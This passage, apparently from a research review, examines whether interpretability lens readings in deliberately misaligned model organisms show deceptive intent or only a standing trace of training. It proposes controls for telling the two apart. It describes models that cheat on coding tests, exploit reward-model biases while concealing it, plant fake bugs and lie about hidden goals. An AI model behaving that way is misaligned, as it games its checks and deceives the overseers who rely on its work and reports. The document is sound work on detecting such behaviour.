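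The position of a word sometimes rules out an interpretation of it. In the silent override, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong value, when the model had no discrepancy to hide. Anthropic's researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described its tool calls as private. "Secret", which appeared after the wrong value, could also come from those instructions.

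### Deceptive intent or a standing signature?

Training can also make such words appear in the lens on many inputs. Researchers first fine-tuned the model in the credit card case on synthetic documents that described ways of cheating on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not as a coding agent.

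*Verbalizable Representations* compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had seen neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning. The comparison used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten as the answer began. The baseline had essentially none, while the altered model had many after the documents alone. Reinforcement learning increased the number, and safety training brought it partly back down.

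In the credit card case, the words come from applying the lens to the "I" that the researchers forced the answer to begin with. The signal was strongest at that token and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens that the model generated itself.

*Verbalizable Representations* describes the credit card result as "a representation of deceptive intent" at the moment the model commits to responding. It later says that implanted misalignment leaves "a standing signature" at the start of the model's responses. These are different claims. An intention to deceive would concern the function the model is about to write, so it should be present when the model is about to cheat and not otherwise. A standing signature is an internal trace of training that appears on many inputs, whether or not the model is acting on it.

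The results fit "tendency to speak" better than "current content". The words were there before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, so reading about cheating was enough to produce them. They also appeared on requests that offered no test to game, where the paper calls the model's visible behaviour unremarkable. The model could in principle have had an intention that it didn't act on across many prompts, but then the words would do very little to help predict its behaviour.

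However, the signature did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding, where this model behaves well, and it grew when training made the model more misaligned and shrank when training made it less so. It may therefore be evidence of a behavioural tendency specific to coding. To find evidence of an intention, researchers would have to compare coding runs in which the model cheated with coding runs in which it did not.

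The other model organism makes the first phrase even harder to defend. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models favour certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, and to exploit these biases while concealing this. The researchers applied the lens at the start of its answers to prompts that gave it a chance to exploit a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, prompts that asked it about itself, and neutral prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. They never appeared for a comparison model, and neither word appeared when the researchers applied the logit lens to this model organism at the same positions.

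The model seems unlikely to have been planning anything about reward models while doing a multiplication. The two words appeared alongside others such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", which suggests they may have become part of how the model represents itself when it starts to speak. They were somewhat more frequent on prompts like the recipe. That increase is more likely than their mere presence to reflect something the model was using at the time, although the subject of the prompt might also explain it.

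The introduction to *Verbalizable Representations* makes the stronger claim that the lens uncovers "internal signatures of their intentions" in the two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats the phrase when it describes how researchers use the lens for auditing.

### What random text reveals about training

A standing signature can be strong enough to read from text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and a fine-tuned version of it on the same 10,000 random texts. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference:

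δ(j) = mean over texts of [h(fine-tuned, j) − h(original, j)]

where j is the position of the token. Both models read the same words, so what remains is mostly the effect of the fine-tuning. The researchers turned δ into words with Patchscopes, and they also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its words included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cat coffee".

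The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could use these results to work out what a model had been trained on. Across 33 model organisms, an agent that had the results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad objective for 91%. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Nothing in the first few tokens of a random web page calls for recommending a stock, so these traces cannot be plans to recommend one.

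Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant trace comes from overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace made those predictions worse. The result for the third was unclear, because almost any such replacement disrupted it.

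Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, but sometimes the model also learned the intended material less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. So a lens that detects "reward" in a deliberately altered model might detect nothing comparable in a model that developed an unwanted behavior during ordinary training.

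*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) complicates the remedy. The researchers used seven training methods to build 61 model organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but four interpretability methods, including the Jacobian lens, still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Mixing in unrelated data made activation oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two others. Training a fresh model on an altered model's answers passed on the quirk and more consistently made it harder to find. The oracles' average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%, and results for the lens showed a similar trend.

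The models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was deceptive. But if two models behave alike and their signatures differ greatly in strength, that strength is a poor guide even to how often a model misbehaves.

### Fifty deceptive answers in a thousand

Suppose that an altered model deceives the user on 50 of 1,000 prompts, and that the lens shows "fake" on all 1,000. For the unaltered model, it never shows the word. "Fake" then identifies the altered model perfectly. As a detector of deception in progress, it does as badly as an alarm that never stops:

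precision = 50 / 1,000 = 5%

false-positive rate = 950 / 950 = 100%

It also flags every deceptive answer, so it could look impressive in a study that reported only the share of lies it flagged. Its AUROC depends entirely on where the honest examples come from.

| Source of the honest examples | AUROC for detecting deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| The unaltered model's 1,000 answers | 1.00 |
| Those answers and the altered model's 950 honest ones | 0.76 |
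| Only the altered model's 950 honest answers | 0.50 |

The middle figure counts each tie as half a success, so it is (1,000 + 950 × ½) / 1,950. Only the last row compares lies with honest answers from the same model, and there the signal does not help tell them apart.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares models' lies about their hidden goals with the same models' honest denials of goals they do not have. With the false-positive rate held to 2%, three methods, including an activation oracle and a probe, caught medians of 39 to 43% of the lies. A signal that was equally strong in every answer would have caught about 2%. The methods evidently detected a difference between the lies and the honest denials, but it could have been a difference in subject matter, since only the lies were about the goal that training had implanted.

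### A source of hypotheses

Nanda thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. He would run it early in an investigation and treat a striking word as some, but not conclusive, evidence that something is going on. He would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in a given investigation, but he says basically no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to help every time.

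Words such as "reward" and "bias" can help an auditor learn what is wrong with a model, even if they appear on every prompt. Nanda was very impressed that these words appeared, because many researchers had needed a while to uncover the same model's hidden objective. He was less impressed by the words in the model that cheats on code, since he suspects that its kind of misalignment is easy to detect anyway. He also warns that training a model organism can make it represent the narrow subject of its training all the time. He had seen evidence of this as an adviser on the study by Minder and colleagues.

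Anthropic tested the lens in a similar role by giving its output to an AI agent that had to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with natural language autoencoders. It did much worse with the lens on the earlier case in which even numbers earned Opus 4.6 a reward. There the lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called "suggestive but far from conclusive". That seems reasonable, given only three disconnected words. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoders, because the researchers based the correct answers on the autoencoders' descriptions.

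One commenter on Nanda's review provides a little data on false positives, from a single Qwen model. The data come from the earlier test, in which the model silently followed hints and the lens only narrowly beat word frequencies (0.746 against 0.690). As a control, the commenter applied the labels from the hinted questions to versions without hints, so there was no hidden influence to find. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter regards as chance. But the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5, so the lens may have been picking up something about the questions themselves.

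### Separating an intention from a signature

The most useful control is a set of matched honest runs. For the credit card case, researchers could collect coding prompts on which the altered model only sometimes cheats, and apply the lens at the same point in each run. If "fake" is equally strong in the honest and cheating runs, it is not evidence of an intention to cheat in a particular run.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows how to build such comparisons. Its models play customer service agents whose employer prefers not to pay what it owes. Before each conversation, a neutral question checks that the model knows what the customer is entitled to. The customer is entitled to the remedy in 64 of the 112 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48, so researchers can compare false refusals with true ones. In a small pilot with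 the Jacobian lens, one of two models had a reading before its answer that depended on the customer's entitlement. In both models, the reading at the moment of decision was lower when the prompt openly called for deception. A monitor that only counted words like "fake" would not have measured this change.

Researchers should also test models doing honest work on material about deception. A model could summarise a fraud trial, translate a story about a forger, or report truthfully that a colleague had planted a fake kernel bug. If "fake" is as strong in those runs as it was when Opus 4.6 planted its own fake bug, the word could reflect the topic or a judgement about the input. The test should cover the text the model writes as well as the text it reads, because the signal in the credit card case appeared at the start of an answer.

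Timing can help distinguish an intention to deceive from a standing signature if researchers read the lens throughout a run, not just at the most striking moments. An intention should appear after the model has a reason to deceive and before it acts, while a standing signature should be present from the start. Merrill and Srivastava's method of cutting off a model's reasoning and sampling many continuations would give an independent estimate of when deception became likely. Researchers could then check whether "fake" rises in the lens before that point, at that point, or only after the model has written the words.

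To find out whether the word affects the model's behavior, researchers would have to remove its direction during the run and compare the result with removing those of equally active words. Anthropic did something similar in the blackmail test, but *Verbalizable Representations* reports no such experiment for the cases here. If "fake" in the kernel case was part of a plan, removing it should make the model less likely to plant the bug. If it was only a topic or a trace of training, removing it should make little difference. If it was a warning, removing it should make the model more likely to plant the bug, so a developer who trained the word away would have made the model worse.
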